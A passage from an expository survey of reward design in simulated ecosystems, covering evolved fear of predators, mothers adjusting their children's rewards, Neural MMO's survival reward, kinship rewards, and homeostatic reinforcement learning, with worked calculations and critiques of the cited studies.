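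Fear evolved less reliably, becoming the dominant trait among prey in three of the five runs. In the other two, most prey had a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong reward for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya hypothesize that living in groups protected these prey and made individual fear less necessary.

In one run, the prey had split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. Members of one liked company and mostly liked the sight of predators, and they formed larger groups. Members of the other had stronger fear, spent more time alone and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The two lineages coexisted for millions of steps before the fearful one became more numerous, between steps 8 and 9 million. These measurements show that different rewards led to different behaviour, but not that groups were a defence, which would require comparing how often predators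 caught grouped and solitary prey.

Wider mouths made it easier for predators to catch prey. The average number of prey fell from 398 with the narrowest mouths to 331 with the widest, and fear and the liking for company both grew stronger. A richer supply of plants also reduced the number of prey, because the extra energy passed up the food chain. As the supply rose by half, the average number of prey fell from 375 to 342, while the number of predators rose from 18.5 to 25.4. In the richest world, most prey had a positive predator weight. However, populations died out so often in that world that Kanagawa and Doya could use only 5 of 13 runs, and the surviving runs may not be typical.

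Among the predators with the widest mouths, the average reward weight for eating became negative, so catching prey lowered their return. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this kept them from wiping out their own food. In one run that ended with the predators extinct, eating weights had been high just before the prey population collapsed.

Explaining restraint by its benefit to the whole population is risky, because a greedy predator can eat the prey that others spare and have more young. Restraint might also look common simply because the researchers excluded the run in which greedy predators died out, which left restrained runs overrepresented among the other five. In one of those five, the predators kept a positive eating weight and their population grew markedly, which contradicts the pattern.

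Finally, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from any agent that touched one. In all five runs that escaped extinction, agents evolved a *positive* reward for seeing a pitfall, probably because food accumulated around the pitfalls, where fewer agents ate it. Many agents died there, but approaching the pitfalls was also a way to collect enough energy to reproduce. Some well-fed agents survived three or four falls.

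Kanagawa and Doya conclude that fear of things that hunt, kill and multiply evolves more readily. Their comparison of predators with pitfalls can't separate these causes, because pitfalls differ from predators in all three respects and also attract food. A moving hazard with the same energy penalty would help show which of them matters.

### Mothers that adjust the reward

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025; preprint 2024) tests a faster way to revise reward functions than random mutation. Mothers adjust their children's rewards based on their own experience, a method he credits to his 2023 work. His creatures, Ents, eat plants, mate by touching and live for up to about 200 simulated seconds. They receive rewards for eating, having offspring and acquiring various items, and a penalty for pain, which includes dying early.

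An Ent inherits from its mother a coefficient for each reward and an expectation of how much of that reward it should have collected by a given age. When it becomes a mother itself, the program compares the two:

- If it has collected more of a reward than expected, its child inherits a slightly higher coefficient and a higher expectation.
- If it has collected less, the child inherits a lower coefficient and a lower expectation.

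This rule ignores whether the rewarded activity is useful, so a mother who has wasted time passes on encouragement to waste more. Ents that waste less time tend to have more offspring and so pass on their adjustments more often, which corrects for this. All Ents share one policy, which learns from everyone's rewards, and Bailey compares the process to a majority vote.

To test it, Bailey introduced coins, which give no energy and take time to collect. Ents started with a reward coefficient of 0.3 for picking one up, the same as for food. Populations survived with 30 coins or fewer every 10 seconds, but always collapsed with 50 or more, because Ents collected coins instead of eating and reproducing. He then started at 10 coins and gradually increased the supply past this limit.

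| What could change during the test | Survived, faster increase | Survived, slower increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Inherited bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and inherited bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and rewards | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour, rewards and inherited bodies | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

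Learning with fixed rewards delayed the collapse by more than half but never prevented it. In the populations that survived by adjusting their rewards, the coefficient for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03. Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mating for them.

Collapse was not inevitable under the original rewards. Bailey notes that an Ent could have earned a higher return by collecting fewer coins, eating more and avoiding the penalty for early death, but the Ents did not learn to do this in time. Changing the reward made up for the limits of the agents' learning, as it did in the box world.

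In the last row of the table, where bodies could evolve as well, the outcome depended on how quickly coins increased. When coins increased slowly, the Ents became smaller and shorter-lived, and their population grew large enough to collect nearly all the coins without collapsing. When coins increased quickly, every such population died out. Bailey suggests that harmful variations in the Ents' bodies started a decline before the rewards had time to adjust.

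He then gave the coins direct effects. When they supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, the reward coefficient for coins rose to the maximum of 1, and the coefficient for eating ordinary food dropped from 0.3 to 0.13 or lower. When the coins were mildly poisonous and increased slowly, their coefficient fell to 0.01 and 9 of 12 populations survived. When they were more poisonous and increased quickly, all 12 populations died, but it is unclear whether the strength of the poison or the speed of the increase was responsible. In another experiment, Ents that had never encountered coins and started with almost no reward for them learned to collect beneficial coins and ignore useless ones.

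Bailey describes his Ents as adapting "without being explicitly encouraged to survive". That is too strong, because an Ent loses 1 point for dying early, initially gains 1 for having offspring, and receives a penalty for pain that never changes. The adjustable coefficients set the rewards for the other activities. The experiments also lack a comparison with random changes to the coefficients, as in Kanagawa and Doya's work. Without one, it is unclear how much of the success came from using the mother's experience and how much from inheritance and selection alone.

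### When selection favours an inaccurate reward

A reward function that copied Kanagawa and Doya's energy rules would give a large positive weight to food and a small negative one to effort. Selection could have produced this function, since energy determined which agents survived and reproduced, but in several cases a different one evolved. Selection favours reward functions that lead to more offspring, and tracking energy accurately is useful only as far as it helps agents reproduce.

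Batali and Grundy could compare evolved rewards to the true values, because each of their worlds had only 16 states and four possible actions, and every state had a fixed effect on fitness. In some of these worlds, agents evolved judgements accurate enough to guide learning. But the judgements also contained systematic distortions, which often made the agents behave more adaptively by making important features of the world easier to learn. Because the true values were known, these distortions are stronger evidence than the liking for effort that an inaccurate reward can be useful.

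An inaccurate reward may also survive because it does little harm, as the taste for poison probably did. A researcher can't tell from the weights alone whether an inaccuracy is useful or merely does little harm. One test would be to release agents whose reward accurately tracks energy into an evolved population and count the descendants of each type. If the accurate agents took over, the inaccuracy was a disadvantage that selection had not yet removed.

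Knowing the reward function is not enough to explain why it evolved. Bailey imagines a population in which the reward for eating rises to its maximum and every other reward falls. An observer would conclude that food mattered most, even if heavy eating had spread because it starved out a rival species that competed for space. In that case, another way of removing the rival could have worked as well. Arguments that use human motives to infer what evolution selected for face the same difficulty.

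Evolved distortions become more dangerous when the world changes. Suppose a designer moved the agents that like pitfalls to a plane where food doesn't collect around pitfalls. Their reward function itself would be outdated, unlike that of the forager among green stones, which was still correct. An agent that kept learning from it would get better at finding pitfalls, and the liking would fade only as agents with a weaker liking had more offspring.

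## Neural MMO and a reward for surviving genes

A designer can also write a survival reward by hand, rather than let selection shape it as in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations. The simplest gives an agent one point for every step it survives. Neural MMO, a simulated world in which up to 128 agents compete for food and water, used this reward, and its agents learned to explore, keep apart and fight. A later project rewarded each agent for every living copy of its genes, including copies in other agents. Those agents learned to spare their relatives, and old ones eventually let young relatives eat them.

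### One point for each step alive

Discounting makes a reward that counts steps alive only a proxy for survival. At one point per step and γ = 0.99, even an endless life earns a discounted return of only 100.

Suppose an agent can either live for exactly 200 steps or take a gamble with an 85% chance of living forever and a 15% chance of dying at once. The 200 steps are worth 100 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) = 86.6 points and the gamble is worth 0.85 × 100 = 85, so the agent prefers to die after 200 steps. The steps after the 200th add only 13.4 points to an endless life, which is less than the 15 points the agent loses on average by risking immediate death.

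The choice depends on γ:

| γ | Certain life of 200 steps | 85% chance of living forever | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 17 | Certain life |
| 0.99 | 86.6 | 85 | Certain life |
| 0.999 | 181.4 | 850 | Gamble |

Discounting at 0.99 affects an agent's choices in the same way as a 1% chance, at every step, that the world will end whatever the agent does. Without that danger, a discounting agent is more short-sighted than survival requires. Neural MMO still used discounting because training without it worked but was less stable. This reward never makes an early death attractive, whereas penalties can.

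### The world of Neural MMO

Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Neural MMO*, modelled their world on massively multiplayer online games, in which many players share a world that keeps running. A small neural network controls each agent. At every step, it receives the 15 by 15 tiles around the agent and chooses one move and one type of attack. The agent gets one point of reward for each step it stays alive, discounted with γ = 0.99, and nothing for eating, exploring or winning a fight.

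An agent starts with 32 units of food, 32 of water and 10 of health. It uses one unit of food and one of water per step. When either runs out, the agent loses one point of health per step, or two if both have run out, so an agent that finds neither dies after about 37 steps. An agent that enters a forest tile gains 5 units of food and strips the tile, which takes 40 steps on average to regrow. One agent therefore needs at least eight forest tiles to feed itself indefinitely. The map's supply of water never runs out.

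The strongest attack takes 10 points of health from an agent on an adjacent tile, enough to kill a healthy one. Two weaker attacks reach farther. Each point of damage also moves one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker. The researchers added this rule to encourage fighting, which did emerge as a strategy. In the main experiments, the program picked the target, always the agent with the lowest health. The agents still had to learn which attack to use and where to stand, and they learned to strike from the edge of their range.

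### What larger populations changed

Suarez and colleagues trained agents in worlds that held at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents at a time. Up to 16 agents shared one network, and the researchers call the agents that share a network a population. The four settings therefore had 1, 2, 4 and 8 populations.

Average lifespan isn't a fair way to compare these settings, because surviving is harder among 127 rivals than among 15. So the researchers put agents from two settings into the same world and compared how long each group lived. The agents trained in the larger setting always lived longer, even though each network had trained on the same number of lives.

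The tournaments changed the number of agents and the number of networks together, so the researchers varied each separately on a single fixed map. Agents explored more of the map when there were more of them. Adding networks led the agents to divide up the map. A single population tended to follow one long path into the interior, while eight populations took many shorter paths through different regions.

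A lone agent can live off the food near its starting point, but a crowd soon eats it all, so agents have a reason to go farther. The researchers attribute the separate territories to the shared networks. An agent can't outcompete others that follow the same policy, so each population does best in an area with enough food for all its members.

Greater coverage alone is weak evidence of learning, since 128 agents would cover more ground than 16 even if they all behaved the same way. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) report a more telling test in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, where they trained agents in populations of up to 4, 32 or 256. Agents from small populations learned a different policy. They stayed near their starting points, and when the researchers placed them in larger populations, they crowded together and starved.

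The evidence for specialisation is weaker. The 2019 paper suggests that rival populations push each other to find "a single advantageous skill or trick", but its maps show only where the agents went. The researchers also set up this experiment so that meeting other agents was a disadvantage. The populations could have formed separate territories just by avoiding each other, even if they all used the same skills.

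### What later versions reward

*Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) replaced the reward of one point per step with a reward of −1 at death and 0 at every other step. At the same γ, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, because the return for a life of K steps is −γᴷ under the new reward and (1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ) under the old one, which is the same quantity shifted and rescaled. The new version also lowered γ to 0.95, which matters more. At that setting, an agent would prefer 200 certain steps to a 99.99% chance of living forever.

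The 2021 version kept the penalty for dying as its default reward. Its agents learned to forage and explore, then to fight each other, and finally to hunt computer-controlled characters that don't fight back and drop equipment when they die. The agents received no direct reward for any of these skills. This is the project's best evidence that a survival reward alone can produce a series of strategies, provided that the agents compete and the world contains something to discover.

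Average lifespan rose while the agents were learning to forage, then fell as they learned to fight. In tests on the smaller maps, agents that could only forage lived for 132 steps on average, and agents that could also fight lived for 52. Each agent is rewarded only for its own survival, so fighting can benefit each agent even though it shortens the average life. An agent's return also depends on how dangerous the other agents have become, so it is a poor measure of the agent's ability here.

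Hand-written scripts lived longer in both cases. A foraging script survived for 252 steps, and a script that also fought survived for 77. On maps of 1,024 by 1,024 tiles, the foraging script survived for 3,224 steps and the trained foragers for 356. Agents that learned from the survival reward found workable strategies, but much better ones existed.

Cooperation was even harder to achieve. When teams of four shared a reward, the agents learned nothing significant until Suarez and colleagues disabled attacks between teammates and added a reward for attacking outsiders. The teams then split into pairs that fought other pairs, which the researchers did not consider a sophisticated strategy.

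Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023), in *Neural MMO 2.0*, let users set tasks for the agents, such as collecting a full set of armour, and reward progress towards them. Even the best entries in the previous competition had not learned to use everything the game offered, and agents on the same team had hardly specialised. The researchers say the likely cause was an "overly broad survival objective" that favours a few dominant strategies, though they did not test this. Their explanation is plausible because they wanted a wide range of skills, but an agent could survive with only some of them.

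Survival still matters for agents with tasks. Choe, Suárez and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, ranked 86 entries by average lifespan and by tasks completed, and found a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. This is unsurprising, since a dead agent can't finish a task and a better-trained agent is likely to do well at both. Because the game rewarded these agents for their tasks, the correlation doesn't show how many tasks an agent would complete if it had trained only to survive. Of the two winning teams, one found that its agents did significantly better without a reward for restoring health, while the other rewarded changes in health.

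### Counting living copies of genes

João Abrantes, Arnaldo Abrantes and Frans Oliehoek built on the 2019 version of Neural MMO. They objected that its agents maximised their own survival, whereas evolution favours genes that survive and spread. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, they gave agents genes and the ability to reproduce, and rewarded them for living copies of those genes.

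Each agent i carries a list of N genes. Its *kinship* with agent j is the share of positions at which the two lists match:

k(i, j) = matching genes / N

At each step that agent i survives, it receives the sum of its kinship with every living agent, including itself:

rₜ = sum of k(i, j) over all agents j alive at t + 1

An agent with no relatives gets one point per step, as in Neural MMO. An agent with two living children, each carrying half of its genes, gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 points.

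When the agent dies, it receives one last payment for the copies that outlive it:

final payment = S₀ + γS₁ + γ²S₂ + …

Here S₀ is the agent's total kinship with the agents alive at the first step after its death, S₁ is the total one step later, and so on. This reward continues the sum the agent was collecting while it lived. Death therefore takes away only the agent's own point per step, and the agent still gets credit for its relatives.

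As an invented example with γ = 0.9, suppose a mother is too old to breed and has two children, each with kinship 0.5. If she keeps her food, all three live for 5 more steps. If she lets the children eat her now, they live for 20 more steps.

| Reward | Return if she keeps her food | Return if the children eat her |
|---|---|---|
| One point per step alive | 4.10 | 0 |
| Living copies of her genes, no final payment | 8.19 | 0 |
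| Living copies of her genes, with final payment | 8.19 | 8.78 |

Only the last reward favours the sacrifice. Rewarding her for relatives while she is alive isn't enough, because without the final reward she gets nothing for the 20 steps after her death.

Calculating this final reward exactly would mean continuing the simulation after each death. In a world that can feed 100 agents, with γ = 0.9, it would have to run for another 88 steps to get within 0.1 points. The researchers estimate the reward instead. Their learning method, E-VDN, is a form of Q-learning that adds up evidence from whole families, and it already estimates future reward for every living agent. When an agent dies, its final reward is the average of the estimates for its surviving relatives, weighted by kinship, or zero if it has none.

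### Four eras in a one-gene world

The researchers tested the reward in two worlds. Each is a grid of 50 by 50 tiles with joined edges and starts with five unrelated agents. An agent eats one unit of food per step and dies when it runs out or passes the age of 50. It can breed between the ages of 5 and 40. Two successful attacks kill a healthy agent, and the attacker gets half of the victim's food.

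In the *asexual* world, each agent has a single gene, and a child is an exact copy of its parent. Kinship is therefore either 0 or 1, and an agent's reward is the size of its family. An agent with more than 20 units of food automatically gives birth when a tile next to it is empty, and passes 10 units to the child. Agents can't learn to refuse to give birth, as agents in NEW TIES did, and a parent can't create food by having children and eating them, as PolyWorld's cannibals did.

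Training went through four eras:

1. **Attacking everyone.** The agents learned to stay alive, and to attack any agent they met.
2. **Reproduction and family violence.** They became good enough at gathering food to breed. The population grew quickly, relatives met more often, and they killed each other at the highest rate in the whole run. Average lifespan fell.
3. **Sparing relatives.** Violence within families dropped as agents began to treat relatives and strangers differently. Average lifespan reached its peak.
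4. **Feeding the young.** Old agents that could no longer breed let younger relatives eat them and didn't fight back. Lifespans became shorter, but the population grew.

The first era plausibly explains the violence of the second. While the only agents alive were unrelated founders, attacking everyone was a good policy, and the agents had no experience that taught them to spare relatives. The forager among the green stones showed the same transfer gap, but these agents were still learning, so the rewards could correct the habit.

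Agents in the third era discovered less than the phrase "kin recognition" suggests. Each agent's observations include a number for its kinship with every agent it can see, so it only had to learn to hold back when that number was high.

In the fourth era, the age limits make the sacrifice worthwhile. Suppose a 42-year-old agent has 16 units of food and finds no more. It will eat about 8 of them before it dies of old age, and the rest will be lost. If a young relative eats the agent now, the relative gets 8 units and can still have children. The strategy is emergent, but it depends on the researchers' decision to end fertility ten steps before death.

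They also tested whether the cannibalism was useful. When they blocked all attacks within one family, that family became smaller over 90 test runs. The same test before the fourth era had the opposite result. This is good evidence that the trained family had come to depend on cannibalism. The test doesn't support their stronger conclusion that cannibalism is essential for the survival of genes in this world, because the family had no chance to learn another strategy after the attacks were blocked.

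The main record of the four eras comes from training with a denser reward, which the researchers call "sugary" and describe in an appendix. At each step, it rewards each agent for the food its relatives collect, weighted by kinship, instead of for the number of relatives alive. This makes it an energy signal for the whole family. It gives faster feedback because a family that forages badly loses reward at once, while its members may take many steps to starve. The paper doesn't specify whether food taken from an eaten relative counts as collected. If it does, agents are rewarded directly for cannibalism.

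The researchers report that the same four eras emerged with the standard reward, which makes that problem less serious, though progress was less even than with the denser reward. Some families fell behind, and when they caught up, this caused enough disruption that the researchers named two episodes the First and Second Family Wars.

### The comparison with CMA-ES

The researchers compared E-VDN with CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary algorithm. CMA-ES draws the weights of many neural networks at random, scores each network, and shifts the next draw towards the best-scoring ones. The researchers first used the total number of family members over time as the score, then switched to the size of the family after 500 steps once the agents could survive and reproduce.

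Both methods used the same small network and 20 processors, and E-VDN used the standard reward. E-VDN's agents formed a larger population, lived longer and had more children than the CMA-ES agents. The CMA-ES families moved diagonally across the grid in a line, which works well for a family that has the world to itself, because each tile has time to refill before anyone returns. When the researchers put the best two families from each method into one world, the CMA-ES families consistently died out quickly.

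E-VDN clearly won in this world, but the result is little evidence about the reward itself, because E-VDN learns from every step of every life, while CMA-ES gets a single score for each network. The researchers also acknowledge that CMA-ES wasn't designed for worlds in which the opponents are learning too. Comparing the gene reward with a reward of one point per step alive, using the same learning method for both, would have isolated the effect of rewarding relatives.

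### Degrees of kinship

In the *sexual* world, each agent has 32 genes and a child inherits half from each parent, so kinship can take 33 values. Two fertile agents must be next to each other to breed, which is dangerous while all the agents are strangers. A single network controlled all the agents and was trained with the denser reward. The founders' genes survived better as training went on, and fertile agents seemed to gather in one part of the map to find mates. The agents shared a network and each received its own position as an input, which makes a common meeting place easier to learn.

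This world was meant to show cooperation that varies with kinship, instead of the all-or-nothing loyalty of teams. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) judge that the results from this world don't clearly demonstrate such cooperation. They test the idea in a much simpler setting, where each of 64 agents has a different list of six genes and plays a game against every other agent. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the opponent b. Each player's reward is its own payoff plus h times the opponent's payoff, where h is the genetic similarity between the two.

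With this reward, cooperating changes a player's total by hb − c, so it raises the total when h is greater than c/b. The agents learned to cooperate when similarity was above about that level and to refuse when it was below. When the reward left out the opponent's payoff, no agents cooperated. The result matches *Hamilton's rule* from biology, which predicts that helping a relative can spread when the benefit, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the cost. The match follows from the arithmetic of the reward, so the experiment mainly confirms that agents can find the threshold by trial and error. They found it without seeing anyone's genes, by learning a separate response to each opponent.

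This measure of similarity gives strangers a higher value than the one biologists usually use, which compares relatedness with the population average and gives a typical stranger a value of zero. Each gene in this game has two variants, so two agents picked at random match at three of six positions on average, and h = 0.5. An agent with this reward would give up 1 point so that a random stranger could gain 3.

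### Is the reward always aligned with fitness?

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* claims that its reward is always aligned with fitness, so an agent that maximises the reward also maximises the survival and reproduction of its genes. This reward has an advantage over rewards for food or for avoiding predators, which can become outdated when rivals change their behaviour, as evolved rewards do. A reward for living copies of genes doesn't become outdated in this way, because it doesn't depend on how those copies come about.

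However, the reward counts copies of genes, while the paper defines evolution as a change in gene frequency. Suppose one action leaves an agent's family with 12 members and its rivals with 30, and another leaves the family with 11 and the rivals with 5. The first action earns a higher reward, although it leaves the family with 29% of the population instead of 69%. If food is limited, the 30 rivals may later crowd the family out, and an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards would take that into account.

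Discounting limits that patience. Suppose the old mother's food would keep her children alive for 15 steps instead of 20. Letting them eat it would still produce more living copies, with a total kinship of 15 over all the steps compared with 10. But at γ = 0.9 the sacrifice is worth 7.94 points and keeping the food is worth 8.19, so she keeps it. Some discounting is necessary, because the final reward could otherwise be infinite.

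An average can also hide the risk of extinction. Suppose a family with plenty of room to grow takes a gamble in each generation that is equally likely to triple its size or wipe it out. After ten generations, its expected size is about 58 times the original, but the chance that any of the family is still alive is about 0.1%. The researchers are aware of this problem and propose a different reward for future work, the logarithm of the ratio of one step's reward to the previous step's, which would make extinction count as an infinite loss.

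Estimating the final reward adds another source of error. In the asexual world, all members of a family have the same reward, so a survivor's estimate at least reflects the genes of the agent that died. In the sexual world, a child's expected reward also includes relatives on its other parent's side, who may share no genes with that agent. Early in training, the estimates are unreliable in both worlds, so the reward for leaving a family behind is unreliable too.

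The researchers describe their reward as aligned but not necessarily *optimally* aligned, in the sense of the optimal reward problem from the box world, so it may not be the best reward to learn from. For example, they trained with the less accurate food reward when they wanted faster progress.

Their reward also requires information that no animal or robot has. The program calculates it by comparing an agent's genes with those of every other living agent at every step, and an exact final reward would require the same comparisons after the agent's death. The paper acknowledges that the reward is "given by God, and therefore, only possible within a simulation".

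## Agents rewarded for keeping their bodies in balance

An agent that earns one point per meal is rewarded for eating even when it is already full. Animals usually stop when they have had enough, because their bodies keep temperature, water, blood sugar and other internal variables within narrow limits, a process called *homeostasis*. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning* builds this process into the reward function. More energy is better only up to a *set point*, the level the body should maintain, and any excess counts as a loss.

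In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), Keramati and Gutkin proposed rewarding an agent for keeping its body in balance, to fill gaps in two older theories. Models of homeostasis describe how an animal corrects a shortage of food, but not how it learns where to find food. Reinforcement learning describes how the animal learns, but takes the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin combined the two using the psychologist Clark Hull's argument from the 1940s that an outcome is rewarding because it reduces a need.

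### What a meal is worth

The agent's *drive* is the distance of its internal variables from their set points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first variable, such as stored food, and h₁* is its set point. The designer chooses n and m. With n = m = 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

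r = β(D now − D next)

β is a positive number that only sets the scale.

Suppose a creature has a set point of 100 for food and 100 for water, and a meal adds 20 units of food and no water. With n = m = 2 and β = 1, the meal earns the following:

| Food before the meal | Reward if water is at 100 | Reward if water is at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | +20 | +8.8 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −20 | −4.7 |

A creature at 90 gets no reward from the meal, which takes it from 10 units below the set point to 10 above. Thirst reduces both the reward for eating when hungry and the penalty for overeating, because most of the drive then comes from the lack of water. Experiments have found something similar in animals, which do less to get food when they are severely thirsty.

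The straight-line distance misses one familiar fact. If the creature isn't thirsty, a meal that stays below the set point earns 20 points however hungry it is. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, therefore require n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the same meal earns 1,600 points for a creature that is 50 units short of food and 800 for one that is 30 short. (The 2011 paper prints m > n > 2, which would make food less rewarding to a hungrier animal.)

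This curve also makes the agent cautious. Suppose the creature is 10 units below its set point and can choose either a certain meal of 10 units or a coin toss between nothing and 20. The certain meal brings it to the set point and earns 100 points. Both results of the toss leave it 10 units from the set point, so the toss earns nothing. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an agent that moved between two compartments with the same average supply of energy learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

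### Why maximising the reward minimises the drive

The central result of the theory takes only a few lines of algebra. Call the starting drive D₀ and the later drives D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. With β = 1, the return is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every later drive appears twice. D₁, for instance, appears once with a minus sign and once multiplied by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms gives

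G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1. The policy with the highest return is therefore the one with the smallest discounted sum of later drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point, and it also holds for paths that never end if the drive stays bounded.

At γ = 1 the result fails. The intermediate drives cancel completely and leave

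G = D₀ − D at the end

Suppose a creature starts 10 units from its set point. It can go there at once or first spend 20 steps at a distance of 50. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 10 points and the detour about 0.9. At γ = 1, both earn 10, even if the detour nearly kills the creature.

Keramati and Gutkin think animals have a reason to discount the future, because without discounting, the rewards would not keep their bodies stable. That follows only if the reward is for *changes* in the drive. A designer could instead subtract the drive itself from the reward at every step, and over a life of fixed length the agent would then stay near its set point without discounting.

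The two designs are closely related, since

D now − D next = −(1 − γ)(D next) + (D now − γD next)

The first part is a small penalty for the drive. The second is a shaping reward of the kind that leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewarding the change in drive therefore leads to the same best policy as penalising the drive with the same γ, but it gives the agent a clear signal as soon as it eats, which may be why it works better in practice. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies and found that rewarding the change in drive performed best.

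### Dying while well fed

The same algebra exposes a gap in the reward. If the agent dies after three steps and its rewards simply stop, its return is

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂) − γ²D₃

The last drive keeps its full weight because no later reward offsets it. It lowers the return by γ²D₃, the same amount the agent would lose if it lived on forever with its drive stuck at D₃. An agent that starves dies with a large drive, so starvation incurs a large penalty. An agent that dies at its set point gets the same return as if it had lived on there forever.

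Another example of the reward gap is a well-fed forager standing beside a cliff. If it lives, it will sometimes be hungry, with a drive of 5 at each step, and its return will be −5. If it steps off the cliff with a full stomach, its return is 0. Stepping off therefore gives the higher return, so the designer has to add a separate penalty for dying that is larger than 5. In a harsher world with a drive of 20 at each step, the penalty would have to exceed 20.

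Keramati and Gutkin examined only dangers inside the body, asking how an animal could learn to avoid lethal internal states without ever visiting one. Their agent could raise or lower a single internal variable by one unit at a time, starting 30 units from the set point. It moved at random at first, but it was unlikely to take many steps in a row in one direction, and whenever it retraced its path, it had already learned that moving away from the set point was punished. Among 100,000 such agents, none strayed more than 61 units from the set point in 1,500 steps. Nothing in the simulation could kill them, but a lethal limit of 50 units would have killed at least one. The agents could also learn from milder punishments before reaching extreme states, which is not possible with a danger such as a cliff.

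### Shivering before the cold

An agent with this reward can learn to push its own body out of balance on purpose. Keramati and Gutkin consider an animal that hears a signal and then enters a cold place, which lowers its temperature by 2 degrees. Its temperature later returns to normal. The animal can shiver when it hears the signal to warm itself by k degrees beforehand.

If the drive is the square of the temperature error, the return is

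G = −(1 − γ)[k² + γ(2 − k)²]

At γ = 0.99, the best k is almost 1. The animal spends one step about a degree too warm and the next about a degree too cold, which is better than spending one step 2 degrees too cold. At γ = 0.5, it warms up by only 0.67 degrees because the coming cold is discounted more heavily. At γ = 1, every choice of k earns a total reward of zero.

In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the signal but no alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agents learned the same response. This strategy is emergent because the reward function includes neither the signal nor warming up.

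It also answers an old objection to Hull's theory, which could not explain why an animal would eat, drink or shiver before it needed to. The explanation is fairly convincing because the behaviour follows from the reward and the discounting alone. But the behaviour isn't evidence for this explanation only, since any learner that penalises temperature error and looks ahead would do much the same.

### When taste replaces nutrition

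Digestion takes hours, so an animal can't wait for its drive to fall before it learns whether a food was worth finding. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it estimates the fall in drive from taste, smell and other sensations, and that this estimate sets the reward.

In one experiment they use as evidence, thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The researchers then switched the green key off and introduced a yellow one. Animals that got water in the mouth from the yellow key soon learned to peck it, but those that got the same amount directly into the stomach never did, although the water would have relieved their thirst equally well. Conversely, animals seek out saccharin, which tastes like food but contains no energy.

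Very tasty food can also raise the level an agent maintains. Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward for each portion. If the drive is the square of the error and a portion contains K units of energy, the agent behaves as if its set point had risen by T/(2K). For instance, a bonus of 40 on portions of 2 units raises the effective set point by 10. In their simulation, agents with ordinary food settled at the set point, while those with tastier food ate more and settled above it. They offer this as a partial explanation of overeating. They added the bonus as an assumption to reproduce the effect, so the simulation shows how a set point could fail to limit eating, but not that people overeat for this reason.

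### A four-legged forager with two nutrients

In the basic theory, the agent's internal state changes only when the agent acts. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that such an agent needs to reach its set point only once and can then do nothing forever. They gave their agent a body that drifts away from the set point on its own and gets tired, so the agent has to keep acting. Whether a homeostatic agent stays active therefore depends on the designer's rules for how its body drifts and tires.

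Naoto Yoshida, whose logarithmic survival reward appeared earlier, has applied the theory to agents with simulated muscles. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged creature with eight motorised joints in a walled arena containing ten red and ten blue food balls, which supply two different nutrients. A neural network receives the creature's posture, the distance to nearby balls in each direction and the level of both nutrients, and sets the force at every joint 20 times per second.

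Both nutrients have a set point of 0. In the standard version, each falls by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball adds 0.1, so the creature needs one ball of each colour about every 33 seconds to stay in balance. It dies if either nutrient falls below −1 or rises above 1, so it can die from eating too much as well as too little. A creature that starts at its set point and finds no food lasts about five and a half minutes.

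The drive is the sum of the two squared errors, and β is 100. If the other nutrient doesn't change, the creature earns 9 points for eating a ball when that ball's nutrient is at −0.5, earns 1 point at −0.1, and loses 1 point at the set point. The creature gets no reward for walking, approaching food or alternating between colours, yet it needs all three to keep its drive low. Yoshida and colleagues report that walking, navigation and foraging that depends on the body's current needs can all develop from such rewards.

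In the theory, homeostasis is the only motive, but the reward function also includes small penalties for tilting the torso and for using force at the joints, added to make training easier. The reward therefore partly specifies balance and gentle movement. Switching between nutrients is a better example of an emergent strategy, because the reward does not specify it.

The main purpose of the study was to compare the creature's diet with those of real animals. Biologists sometimes give an animal only one food, with the wrong balance of nutrients, so that it must eat too much of one or too little of the other. Species compromise in different ways:

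- Some stop at the point closest to their ideal intake of both nutrients.
- Others end up with an excess of one that equals the shortage of the other.
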